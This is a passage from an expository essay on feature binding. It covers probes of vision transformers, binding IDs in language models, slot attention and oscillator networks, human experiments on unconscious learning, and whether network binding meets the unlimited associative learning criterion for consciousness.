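An XOR signal does not show which features belong to which object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a vision transformer's representations of two image patches show that the patches belong to the same object. The transformer represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers update these lists through attention, in which each patch takes in information from other patches, with more weight on those that match it in some learned respect.

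The simplest probe, which adds up a value for each patch, did poorly. It would fail with any network, for the same reason that a weighted sum fails the biconditional task. Given two patches from a dog and two from a chair, the scores of the two same-object pairs add up to the same total as the scores of two mixed pairs that use the same four patches, so the probe cannot score every same-object pair above every mixed pair. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about how the network stores the information.

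Their best probe multiplies the two patches together. With **x** and **y** as the patches' lists, its score is

σ(**x**ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂**y** + *b*)

The matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ reduce each list to a shorter one. The probe multiplies matching entries of the shorter lists and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Attention compares patches in much the same way. For six of the seven models, the table shows the accuracy at the best layer. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time.

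| Model | What training required | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Consistent output for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | The same | 88.8% |
| DINOv2-Small | The same | 86.7% |
| Supervised transformer | Naming the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

The low score for MAE suggests that the signal depends on training, not on the architecture alone. Li and colleagues also tested whether the probe was only detecting that two patches show the same kind of thing. A probe that first classified each patch and then compared the classes did worse. In a picture with several red cars and a red boat, DINOv2's middle layers separated the individual cars, but its later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

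To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's activity that the probe reads, shuffled it among the patches of an image, and retrained the output layers on two tasks. They scored both tasks by how well predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Overlap fell from 44.1 to 39.2 percent when the task was to label each region by class, and from 35.1 to 28.2 percent when it was to outline individual objects. The relative loss was almost twice as large for outlining, as expected if the signal concerns objects. Giving every patch of an object the object's average signal raised the outlining score to 37.0 percent but slightly lowered the labeling score.

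These changes are modest, and shuffling some other part of the activity might also have lowered performance. Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that binding causes good performance. The signal correlated only weakly with attention (0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers).

### How far the signal reaches

A high average accuracy can hide failures on large objects, because patches from one object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's estimate that two patches share an object changes with the distance *d* between them. For pairs that really do share one, the estimate followed

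*P*(same) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

where λ sets how quickly it falls and *c* is the level at which it settles. In one test with DINOv3, it fell from 0.69 for neighbouring patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5 percent for the smallest objects and 61.6 percent for the largest.

Singal acknowledges that some falloff is unsurprising because nearby patches tend to look alike. He relies more on *c*, which he interprets as a weak signal linking distant patches. But *c* was about 0.43 in this test, and he had trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. A value below 0.5 would be evidence of binding only if distant patches from different objects scored even lower.

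Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Matching the pairs for distance or object size did not remove the gap. A simple measure of how similar the patches look produced a gap only about half as large. The signal therefore partly reflects the class of the object a patch belongs to, which would make it less reliable for telling two similar cars apart.

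### Tags in language models

Language models face a version of the same problem. After reading that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris, a model has to remember who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark a name and its attribute with a matching pair of vectors, called a binding ID. To a first approximation, the activity at each word is a sum:

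- Alice: content of "Alice" + *e*₁
- Shanghai: content of "Shanghai" + *a*₁
- Bob: content of "Bob" + *e*₂
- Paris: content of "Paris" + *a*₂

The vectors *e*₁ and *a*₁ form one tag, and *e*₂ and *a*₂ form another. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the attribute whose vector is paired with *e*₁.

If this account is right, adding *a*₂ − *a*₁ to the activity at "Shanghai" and subtracting it at "Paris" should swap the cities' tags without changing the cities themselves, so the model should place Alice in Paris. Also swapping *e*₁ and *e*₂ should restore the original pairing. The difference *a*₂ − *a*₁ can be estimated by averaging over many sentences, which cancels out the content of particular words. Such edits do redirect the model's answers, whereas randomly chosen vectors do not work as tags. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the model makes the specific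 mistake expected under this account.

Feng and Steinhardt found that vectors between two valid tags, or further along the same line, often work as tags too, so valid tags are not limited to a fixed set. But the model has trouble distinguishing tags that are close together, which limits how many can be used reliably at once.

The tags do not depend on the words they join, so a model can bind a name to a city even if it has never seen the two together, and it does not need a separate conjunction unit for every possible pair.

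Later work found that tags based on order are only part of the explanation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models on ten tasks with longer lists. Suppose a list includes the fact that Ann loves pie, and the question is who loves pie. A model can retrieve the answer in three ways:

- By position: it finds where in the list the pair with "pie" stands, and retrieves the name from that pair.
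- By word: it looks for the name bound to "pie".
- By direct pointer: it follows a reference to "Ann" herself.

In an ordinary list, all three lead to Ann. An experimenter can separate them by transplanting activity from a different list, so that each leads to a different name.

The positional method became unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models relied more on the other two methods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formal model that agreed with the language models' predicted next words 95 percent of the time. So binding IDs are not a single, uniformly reliable mechanism, and results from two-item sentences do not carry over directly to long ones.

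### Tags in vision-language models

In models that also process images, an object's position in the picture can serve as its tag. Assouel and colleagues call these tags position IDs and identified two sets of attention heads that use them. (An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer.) When the model is asked for the shape of the red object, position ID heads first find the red object's tag, and feature retrieval heads then use that tag to fetch the shape from the same position.

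Like binding IDs, position IDs do not depend on what they tag, so the network needs no special units for combinations such as a red square and a green circle. But if nearby places have similar IDs, the second step may fetch a neighbouring object's shape, which would help to explain the swaps between neighbouring objects in the behavioural tests.

Location may also explain part of Li and colleagues' result. In an image with four identical cars, they compared matching patches, such as the same part of each car's door. The differences formed a separate cluster for each car, which they interpret as a code for the individual object. But the patches look the same and differ mainly in location, so the clusters could encode location instead. Location also became harder to read from DINOv2's later layers, where the model increasingly treated the red cars as one group.

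### Slot attention

The networks described so far developed binding codes without a component designed for binding. In 2020, Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention, a module designed for binding that sorts the parts of an image into a small number of lists called slots. Ideally, each slot describes one object.

Let **x**ᵢ be the features at place *i* in the image and **s**ⱼ the contents of slot *j*. The functions *k*, *q* and *v* are learned weighted sums, and *D* is the length of the vectors that *k* and *q* produce. Leaving out some rescaling, the module works as follows:

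1. It fills each slot with random numbers from a learned distribution.
2. It scores how well each place matches each slot: *M*ᵢⱼ = *k*(**x**ᵢ) · *q*(**s**ⱼ) / √*D*
3. It divides each place among the slots according to these scores: *A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*M*ᵢₗ), where the sum runs over all slots.
4. It averages the features that each slot has won: **u**ⱼ = Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*(**x**ᵢ) / Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ
5. It uses **u**ⱼ to update the slot, through a small gated recurrent network and a further layer of hidden units.
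6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 a few times.

Step 3 makes the slots compete for each place. If a place scores 2 with one slot and 0 with another, the first slot gets 88 percent of it and the second gets 12 percent. Each slot then moves towards the features it received, which raises its score for similar places in the next round. Ordinary attention instead divides each slot's attention among the places, so two slots could describe the same object.

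The slots need a random start because two slots with the same contents would get the same scores, shares and updates, and would never separate. The features **x**ᵢ also have to include position, because otherwise matching parts of two identical cars would get the same scores and end up in the same slots.

In the unsupervised version, the network learns by reconstructing the image from its slots, so the objects don't need labels. According to Li and colleagues, slot models produce robust object representations for artificial and real images. But slot attention is an extra module outside the main transformer, which makes it harder to train and scale. Li and colleagues think better training objectives or small changes to ordinary transformers may be enough to fix binding failures.

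### Synchrony

Timing can also bind features. Suppose units for red, green, square and circle are all active over the same period. If the red and square units fire together, and the green and circle units fire together at a different moment, the timing shows which features belong to the same object.

The Kuramoto model, which the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto developed to study coupled oscillators, describes how units can fall into step. Each unit goes through a repeating cycle, and its phase θ is its position in that cycle. For two units with the same natural speed ω and a connection of strength *K*, the phases change at the rates

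dθ₁/d*t* = ω + *K* sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/d*t* = ω + *K* sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the gap φ = θ₁ − θ₂ changes:

dφ/d*t* = −2*K* sin φ

The gap between the units shrinks to zero if *K* is positive and settles at half a cycle if *K* is negative. Positive connections between features of one object and negative connections between objects would therefore sort the features into groups. If the natural speeds differ by more than 2|*K*|, the units never lock together.

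*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) builds deep networks from units of this kind. Each unit is an arrow that can point in several dimensions, and repeated updates turn connected arrows towards or away from one another. The units can replace ordinary ones in convolutional or attention layers. The paper reports that these networks are competitive with slot models at discovering objects in images. They also improved attention's performance on reasoning tasks and were more robust to random noise and to deliberately misleading changes in the input.

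Oscillating units can work alongside threshold units. In *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025) suggest that threshold units represent how strongly a neuron fires, while oscillatory units help neurons exchange information by changing their frequency. In their combined memory network, the oscillators in effect adjust the connections between the threshold units. The proposal is mathematical, and the object-discovery results do not test whether brains bind features in this way.

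### Comparing the codes

The table shows how each code could represent that red and square belong to the same object, and whether it can distinguish two identical red squares.

| Code | What links red and square | Two identical objects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction unit | A unit for the pair | Only with a copy of the unit at each place | The number of units |
| Shared tag | Matching vectors added to both features | Yes, with different tags | The model confuses similar tags |
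| Location | A tag for the place they share | Yes | Neighbouring or overlapping objects |
| Slot | Storage in the same slot | Yes, if the features include position | A fixed number of slots |
| Synchrony | The same phase | Yes, with separate units for each object | Phases that are too close together |

The codes overlap in practice. Position IDs are shared tags derived from locations, and slots need position to separate identical objects. Synchrony also needs position, or something like it, because a single unit for red cannot have two phases at once. Of the five codes, shared tags and locations have the best evidence of use in large pretrained models. Conjunctions are easy to decode from such models, but Marks's probes do not show that the models use them. The evidence for slots and synchrony comes from networks built to have them.

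Training can link a conjunction unit directly to an outcome such as food or danger. The other four codes record which features go together but not what the combination predicts. If a slot contains separate features for red and square, and the network values the slot by adding up their weights, it can distinguish a scene with a red square and a green circle from one with a green square and a red circle. But it cannot learn that red squares and green circles predict food while green squares and red circles do not. Learning that rule requires hidden units that combine the contents of a slot nonlinearly. The network can reuse these units for every slot, so binding lets it apply what it learns about red squares to a red square anywhere in the scene.

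## Human experiments on binding and learning without awareness

Birch and colleagues predict that people cannot learn to discriminate new compound stimuli that they do not consciously perceive. Testing this requires human subjects, because only people can report whether they experienced a stimulus. Trace conditioning, second-order conditioning of compounds and rapid changes to a stimulus's value should also be impossible when someone reports never having seen the stimulus. Simpler learning may still be possible, such as telling two simple stimuli apart or conditioning with no gap between stimulus and outcome.

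Success at a task is evidence of experience only if a system with experience is more likely to succeed than one without it. If people can bind features and learn compounds just as well without consciously seeing the stimuli, a network's success at the same tasks is weak evidence that it experiences anything.

### Hiding a stimulus and checking that it is hidden

In backward masking, an experimenter briefly shows a stimulus and then replaces it with a pattern, so that the participant reports seeing only the pattern. Continuous flash suppression can hide a picture for longer. According to *The influence of signal strength on conscious and nonconscious neural processing*, one eye receives the picture while the other receives rapidly changing images that suppress it. High-contrast pictures are harder to suppress. Experimenters can also use the attentional blink, in which people miss the second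 of two items that appear in quick succession.

People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but can often guess correctly whether something there is moving up or down. Birch and colleagues predict that these people will be unable to learn about new compound stimuli in that region.

Researchers disagree about how to establish that a stimulus was perceived unconsciously. Some use a subjective threshold, below which participants believe they are guessing. Others use an objective threshold, below which participants' guesses are no better than chance. People sometimes do better than chance while believing they are guessing, so a stimulus can count as unconscious by the first standard but not by the second.

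Critics of the subjective standard say that a participant who glimpsed the stimulus may deny seeing it out of low confidence. Scott, Samaha and colleagues (2018), in *Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations*, defend the subjective standard because the objective one makes the stimulus weaker than it needs to be, so a failure to learn might reflect a poor signal rather than the lack of awareness. Birch and colleagues' prediction concerns what people report, which favours the subjective standard, but a participant who cautiously says "I was guessing" may still have experienced something.

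Awareness of a stimulus also differs from awareness of what it predicts. Someone can see every picture in an experiment without noticing that one of them always comes before a shock.

### Conditioning with unseen pictures

In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues (2014) showed pictures of snakes and wallabies to one eye and suppressed them by showing a mask to the other. Participants' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, came to differ between pictures that did and did not predict a shock. This happened even with pictures of wallabies, although some researchers had suggested that only evolutionary threats, such as snakes, could support unconscious fear learning. Participants saw the pictures clearly in the first and third blocks of trials and masked in the second and fourth, so learning from the visible blocks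 may have contributed to the result.

Birch's 2019 essay *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* also cites an experiment by Raio and colleagues, *Nonconscious Fear Is Quickly Acquired but Swiftly Forgotten*. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli*, a later experiment that measured skin conductance and pupil size, likewise found that unconscious learning took only a few trials and faded quickly once the unpleasant outcome stopped. This learning depended on coarse patterns of light and dark, whereas people who could see the stimuli also learned about ones that contained only fine detail.

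Unseen stimuli can also guide actions. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* summarizes experiments in which people's performance improved because unseen cues predicted which response would succeed. Some conditioning does not need the brain. Birch describes experiments in which rats with severed spinal cords learned to avoid shocks to their legs, although no signal from the legs could reach the brain.

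Birch thinks Lipp and colleagues' experiment comes close to showing UAL without awareness, because a picture of a wallaby is a new compound of visual features. But he does not count it as a counterexample, since it involved no second-order conditioning. Under the stricter 2020 prediction, people cannot learn to discriminate new compounds without awareness, whether or not second-order conditioning is involved. If Lipp and colleagues' result is sound and a wallaby picture is enough of a compound, the result contradicts the 2020 prediction but not the thesis Birch assessed in 2019.

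Pictures are probably not adequate compound stimuli, though, because telling two photographs apart does not require configural learning. The photographs differ in many simple ways, such as whether one corner is bright or dark, and a participant could learn which one predicts the shock from a single such difference.

The evidence for unconscious conditioning is weaker than the number of positive results suggests. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* (Mertens and Engelhard, 2020) examined 41 studies that concealed the relation between the stimulus and the outcome and checked whether participants had noticed it. It found at least one methodological problem in 39 of them. Two statistical checks for selective reporting of favourable results both raised concerns.

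*Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces* describes the results of masked fear conditioning as inconsistent. It lists experiments by Raio and Lipp and their colleagues among the successes and one by Peper and Karcher as a failure. It also notes the criticism that some brain-imaging studies did not control awareness well enough, which may have inflated their effects.

Studies with weak controls for awareness do not always find learning. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something because it appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. *Subliminal influence on preferences* (2017) reports that Stahl and colleagues found no such effect in six experiments with brief, masked stimuli, even though participants could identify the stimuli slightly better than chance.

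### Learning which unseen items go together

Katharina Henke and colleagues studied whether people can associate two things without seeing either. In experiments described in *Relational Memory Is Evident in Eye Movement Behavior*, the researchers paired a hidden face with a hidden occupation, such as pianist. When participants later saw the face and guessed whether the person was an artist or an academic, they responded faster if their guess matched the hidden occupation.

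Scott and colleagues tested whether people can form such associations between sight and hearing. They recruited 60 volunteers for each of five experiments. In the third, the procedure on each trial was as follows:

1. While the participant responded to arrows on a screen, the program played two men's names too quietly to hear, and followed each with a written profession too faint and brief to see. One profession was creative and the other was not, as in "Mike, pianist" and "Paul, accountant".
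2. The program presented each pair twice and then asked whether the participant had seen or heard any words.
3. It played one of the names audibly and then showed one of the professions visibly.
4. The participant classified the profession as creative or uncreative as quickly as possible.

If people had learned the pairs, the name should affect how quickly they classified the profession. It did, but they were slower when the name and profession belonged together, by about 14 milliseconds in the first experiment. Scott and colleagues attribute this to a known effect in which the name prompts a response, and holding that response back until the profession appears makes it slower to produce.

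The table shows the results. The effect size is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect, and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against it.

| First item | Second item | People analysed | Effect size | Bayes factor |
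|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken name, unheard | Spoken profession, unheard | 58 | 0.37 | 6.9 |
| Written name, unseen | Written profession, unseen | 55 | 0.36 | 5.9 |
| Spoken name, unheard | Written profession, unseen | 60 | 0.33 | 6.3 |
| Spoken name, audible | Written profession, visible | 57 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Tones, unheard | String of symbols, unseen | 52 | 0.27 | 2.1 |

To set the visual threshold, Scott and colleagues shortened the display until a participant reported guessing on six trials in a row. A participant can meet this criterion while still recognizing some words. Someone who recognized a word with some confidence on one display in ten would have a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of giving six "guess" responses in a row. They therefore checked again during the test, discarded trials on which participants reported a word resembling a hidden one, and weakened the stimuli further. When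 they also discarded every trial on which a participant reported any word, the Bayes factor stayed above 6 for the experiment combining sight and hearing but fell to about 2.5 for the purely visual one.

Scott and colleagues expected a stronger effect when people could see and hear the pairs, but found no reliable effect. Participants answered faster and made more errors, perhaps because they tried to anticipate the profession. If clearly perceived pairs don't slow people down, accidentally perceiving a few pairs probably doesn't explain the slowing either, unless faint perception works differently from clear perception.

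The same experiment does not establish whether awareness helps people learn, because the Bayes factor of 0.7 is inconclusive and participants did the task differently when they could perceive the words. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch suggests that awareness may make learning across the senses faster and more reliable without being strictly necessary.

None of these pairs required configural learning, because each name had only one meaning. A participant could link Mike with the "creative" response and Paul with the "uncreative" one. Participants had already practised classifying the professions in plain view, so all they learned without awareness was which profession went with which name.

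The fifth experiment comes closest to testing sensitivity to arrangement. Participants classified strings of symbols as symmetrical or asymmetrical. One symmetrical string had four opening brackets, four dashes and four closing brackets, while an asymmetrical string used the same twelve symbols with the dashes at the end. Telling these two apart requires attention to order. But many other strings used different symbols, so participants could often distinguish the two strings in a trial without it. They had again practised with all the strings beforehand. This was the weakest of the four positive results, and Scott and colleagues had to exclude 24 percent of the trials.

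### Binding features of unseen objects

Other experiments concern features of a single object. Keizer, Hommel and Lamme (2015), in *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding*, tested whether people linked the orientation and location of a masked Gabor patch (a small, blurred patch of stripes). Such tests usually rely on a feature being harder to process when it reappears paired with a different feature. Keizer and colleagues found signs of binding even when people were unaware of the patch, and concluded that binding does not require consciousness.

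However, orientation and location are easy to bind together. Neurons in the primary visual cortex already respond to lines of a particular orientation at a particular place, so the brain does not have to combine information from separate areas. Keizer and colleagues' result does not show that people can unconsciously keep track of which colour belongs to which shape when several objects are present.

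Some evidence about colour and shape comes from patients with visual extinction, a result of brain injury. They can see an object by itself but often miss it when another appears on the opposite side. *Unconscious familiarity based color form binding* reports that they missed objects less often when the objects had their usual colours. Their brains must therefore have combined colour and shape before they became aware of the object. But patients already associate yellow with bananas, and could use that memory without being able to bind an arbitrary colour to a new shape.

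The same limit applies to an experiment by Faivre and colleagues that Scott and colleagues describe. Participants combined the sound of a number or letter with its written form without being aware of either, but they had learned that the two went together long before the experiment.

According to *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, some patients with parietal damage or cortical blindness join lines and angles into shapes, complete partly hidden figures and group neighbouring elements, even when they report seeing nothing. Some parietal patients wrongly combine features of separate objects, so joining the parts of one shape may depend on a different process.

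In healthy people, the results depend on the method. Kimchi, Devyatko and Sabary (2018) cite an experiment in which people grouped hidden elements by closeness and by brightness. But findings conflict on whether people unconsciously perceive illusory contours, the edges that seem to join separate pieces into a shape, partly because experimenters hide the pieces in different ways.

Replications have also given mixed results. *Unconscious information integration* (Van Opstal and Rooyakkers, 2022) reports that several attempts to repeat earlier findings had cast doubt on them. Its own replication succeeded, but integration depended on how large an area the information was spread over, so the layout of the display may explain some of the failures.

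### Compounds whose parts mean something else

These experiments tested whether people can bind familiar or simple features, associate a stimulus with an outcome, or associate two items with each other. A learner without configural learning could succeed at each of these tasks. None of the experiments used a patterning task or a biconditional discrimination with stimuli that people could not perceive.

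Sequence learning may come closer. Scott and colleagues cite experiments by Rosenthal and colleagues in which people learned complex sequences of hidden stimuli. A sequence can be designed so that only the last two items together predict the next, and learning it requires information about their combination. This would still differ from a test in which a compound of features predicts food or a shock.

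Second-order conditioning is also largely untested. Birch knew of no experiment that had looked for it with subliminal stimuli, successfully or not. Henke and colleagues found something similar with words, though without reward or punishment. After subliminal presentations of "bicycle" with "rain" and "rain" with "pen", people tended to treat "bicycle" and "pen" as related.

A biconditional discrimination with masked coloured bars could test the compound prediction directly. Participants would receive a shock after red vertical and green horizontal bars, but not after red horizontal or green vertical ones. The same participants would also train on a simple discrimination, such as red from green, under the same masking. Birch and colleagues would expect them to learn the simple discrimination but not the biconditional one.

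But that result alone would not show that awareness made the difference. The biconditional task is harder than the simple discrimination even when people can see the stimuli, and masking interrupts visual processing as well as awareness. Experimenters would need a comparison group who could see the bars, but degraded enough that they learned the simple discrimination as slowly as the masked group. If this group learned the biconditional task and the masked group did not, the masked group's failure would be easier to attribute to a lack of awareness. Blindsight studies have the same problem, because the damage that removes awareness may also destroy the visual information needed to combine features.

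If people learned the task without awareness, the prediction would be wrong. Birch points out that consciousness could still make such learning faster or more reliable. But researchers would then have to compare how well people learn with and without it, because success alone would no longer distinguish conscious from unconscious learning.

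## Arguments about whether network binding meets the criterion

Networks can learn negative patterning, and large models can track which features belong to which object. Whether this amounts to the compound perception that unlimited associative learning (UAL) requires depends on what a system must have to qualify. The table lists four arguments, each with a different answer.

| What matters | Premise about the criterion | Premise about networks | Conclusion |
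|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A system meets it by learning about a combination in a way that learning about the parts cannot explain | Small networks learn XOR | These networks meet it |
| Mechanism | A system meets it only through layered, predictive, two-way processing and a memory for compounds | Many networks lack some of these | These networks do not meet it, however well they perform |
| Percept | A system meets it by representing a whole while keeping its parts distinct | Some networks do both | These networks meet it |
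| Origin | UAL marks consciousness where it first evolved | People who already have UAL build artificial networks | A network with UAL but no consciousness would not refute the marker |

The argument from origin reaches a conclusion about the marker, while the other three reach conclusions about networks.

### Counting any system that passes the tasks

Bronfman and colleagues give some support to the argument from tasks, because they define UAL by what an animal does before they discuss the mechanisms behind it. If a bee's behaviour is enough to show that it has UAL, a network's behaviour should arguably be enough too.

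The tasks require very little. A network with two hidden units can solve XOR. Its two inputs are each either on or off, so it can encounter only four displays. Hardly anyone would call this network conscious, so a defender of the marker has to explain why the same success counts as evidence of consciousness in an animal.

Proponents of UAL can answer that the compound feature marks consciousness only as part of the whole cluster. The XOR network has no input for a new stimulus and no memory to bridge a gap in time, and nothing it has learned can serve as a reward in later learning. Birch also emphasises the whole cluster, because people may be capable of some components without awareness. Even honeybees have not yet been shown to meet this standard. Experiments have shown that bees can learn about new compound pictures and, separately, that they can do second-order conditioning with odours.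 According to Birch's 2019 review, nobody had looked for second-order conditioning with new compounds.

This reply excludes the XOR network, even though the network has something like the compound feature. But an engineer could try to add the other features. Recurrent networks have already learned patterns across a delay. In temporal-difference learning, a common way to train artificial agents, a stimulus that precedes a predictor of reward gains some of that predictor's value, which produces second-order conditioning. None of the network experiments on compound tasks tested all five features in one system, but there is no obvious obstacle to building a system that has them all.

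The cluster is informative in animals because its features support one another, which would not necessarily be true of such a system. Birch and colleagues explain how this support works in the wild. An animal that sees part of a pattern has to associate it with the whole. Once the whole has a value, learning that something else predicts the part counts as second-order conditioning. To compare two patterns, the animal has to hold one in memory while inspecting the other, an ability that is also useful for trace conditioning. A predator can move in near a food source, so the animal also has to be able to revise what it has learned. They acknowledge that no feature logically implies another.

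A programmer can therefore build in one feature without the others, as Rafiee and colleagues did for trace conditioning with their hand-designed systems. Compound learning is some evidence that an animal has the other features, but it may not be evidence that a network has them.

The cluster reply also does not explain why abilities that can each occur without experience should produce it together. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal raise this objection in *The Extra Ingredient* to the eight hallmarks that UAL supposedly requires. They argue, for example, that the cerebellum unconsciously integrates movement signals over time, and that an immune response can distinguish self from other. They grant that the hallmarks might be sufficient together, but see no reason to think so, because the hallmarks seem almost unrelated.

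In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) respond by describing an architecture that connects the hallmarks. But if the architecture is what matters, passing the tasks matters only as evidence that a system has it.

### Requiring a particular mechanism

Bronfman and colleagues hold that UAL needs three mechanisms. One is a value system that takes the animal's overall bodily state into account, so that water is a strong reward for a thirsty animal but not for one that has just drunk. The other two, which concern compounds directly, are a layered system that binds features and a distinct memory for the resulting patterns.

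They also require the layers to be predictive. In predictive coding, a higher layer sends predictions down to a lower one, which sends back the difference between those predictions and its actual input. For example, a layer that has recognized a ball would predict signals for roundness from below. If the signals indicate a corner instead, the error travels up and the higher layer updates its representation.

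The table compares this design with common kinds of network.

| Requirement | Feedforward network | Recurrent network | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several layers | Yes, if deep | Optional | Yes |
| Learning from prediction errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Higher layers predict lower ones | No | Only in special designs | No |
| Feedback while processing an input | No | Yes, though not always from higher to lower layers | Only through the words it has already produced |
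| Memory for compounds | In the weights | In the weights and current activity | In the weights and activity kept from earlier text |

Backpropagation sends errors backwards through a network to change its weights, but it does not change how the network processes the current image. A transformer that generates text has a loop of sorts, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but this is not the constant exchange between neighbouring layers that Bronfman and colleagues describe. On a strict reading, feedforward networks and ordinary transformers therefore do not meet the requirement, and a recurrent network could meet it only with the right connections.

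The case for layers is partly mathematical, because a network needs a hidden layer to solve XOR. But one hidden layer is enough, which is much less than the multi-level hierarchy in the 2016 account.

The argument for predictive coding is weaker. Bronfman and colleagues argue that because conditioning depends on prediction error, the layers that construct a compound must also work by prediction. But an animal can learn from the difference between the food it expected and the food it got without its visual system predicting its own input. Rescorla and Wagner's rule models learning from this difference without any signals from higher layers to lower ones. Bronfman and colleagues also call predictive coding the most efficient way to infer the causes of sensory signals, but that doesn't make it the only way.

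The argument for requiring a dedicated memory rests mostly on anatomy. A learner must store something about a compound to recognize it later, but ordinary weights can do that. Bronfman and colleagues support the claim that the memory is a distinct system by pointing to structures such as the hippocampus in vertebrates, the mushroom bodies in insects and the vertical lobe in octopuses. But rats with hippocampal damage have learned biconditional discriminations, so at least some compound learning does not depend on the hippocampus. Bronfman and colleagues also allow one structure to perform several of the functions in their model, and give the mushroom bodies as an example. If an insect can store compounds in tissue that also does other work, it is hard to object to a network storing them in shared weights.

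Anatomy still provides some evidence. Bronfman and colleagues think that UAL evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs. If so, similar structures in all three groups would suggest that these structures help animals achieve it. But evolution has to work with living tissue and by small changes, limits that engineers do not face.

UAL's proponents have since relaxed the requirement. In 2021, Birch and colleagues described an architecture in which a central association unit has two-way links to units for sensation, movement, memory and evaluation. The architecture is compatible with predictive coding but does not depend on it. They also concede that a purely feedforward system could in theory have UAL, though they see no reason to think one could have evolved.

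The "unfolding argument" of Doerig, Schurger and Herzog starts from the fact that a feedforward network can reproduce what a recurrent network does over a fixed number of steps. The feedforward network needs a separate copy of the recurrent units for each step, so 16 units running for 50 steps become 800 units in 50 layers. The two networks give the same outputs, so no test of behaviour within those 50 steps can distinguish them.

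This copying requires many more resources when the system learns. The weights change from trial to trial, and the copies have to include those changes across the enormous number of trials in an animal's lifetime. Evolution would plausibly never produce such a system. Compound learning in an animal can therefore be evidence of two-way processing, but researchers have to check an artificial network's wiring to establish it.

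They could also question whether the wiring matters. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) considers what deep learning might reveal about human learning. It mostly compares people and networks by what they do as learners, which does not require networks to resemble brains in detail. But Rothschild's subject is learning, and experience might depend on details that don't affect what a system learns. Someone who accepts that possibility can no longer treat learning as sufficient evidence of experience in a machine.

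### Keeping the whole and its parts

Bronfman and colleagues list "unity and diversity" among the characteristics of consciousness, meaning that someone perceives the features of a compound as one coherent thing rather than independently. In their 2025 account, Jablonka and Ginsburg add that the perceiver can still discern the parts.

UAL's authors have not turned this idea into a test for networks, but their wording suggests one with two conditions:

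- **Unity:** the network can learn a response to a combination that its responses to the parts do not explain. If there are several objects, exchanging features between them must be able to change the response.
- **Diversity:** the same internal activity still lets the network use each part separately. For example, a network that has learned that red squares predict food should still be able to report the square's colour.

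This test is an extrapolation, and the researchers who proposed UAL might not accept it. It is simplest to apply to the units a network could use to solve XOR. The table shows their activity for each display.

| Present | Conjunction unit alone | Two counting units | A, B and a conjunction unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
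| A and B | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

A lone conjunction unit signals the pair but responds identically to A alone, B alone and neither. The counting units can solve XOR but cannot distinguish A from B. The three units in the last column preserve both the pair and its parts. A network with the counting units and a network with these three can give identical answers to XOR, but the test distinguishes them.

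The network in the last column passes the test with only two inputs and one hidden unit. If passing were enough for experience, this network would have experience. The test therefore identifies at most one component of compound perception.

The criterion is harder to meet with several objects. A list of features represents the parts but not the whole objects, because it doesn't record which features belong together. Conjunction units can represent whole objects if each unit takes its inputs from one place. The network can even recover the colour red by checking every unit that represents a red object, but it has to learn the link between each of those units and red separately.

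Shared tags, locations and slots preserve the parts better, but they do not by themselves give a combination its own meaning. A network can meet both conditions by adding conjunction units to one of these codes while keeping the original features available.

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the activity it receives instead of replacing that activity, so one list of numbers can contain both a conjunction and the features that produced it. To find out whether a trained model uses both, researchers would have to change an object's colour signal without disturbing its shape signal, and change the pairing of colour and shape without disturbing either. Experiments on tags have done something close to the second.

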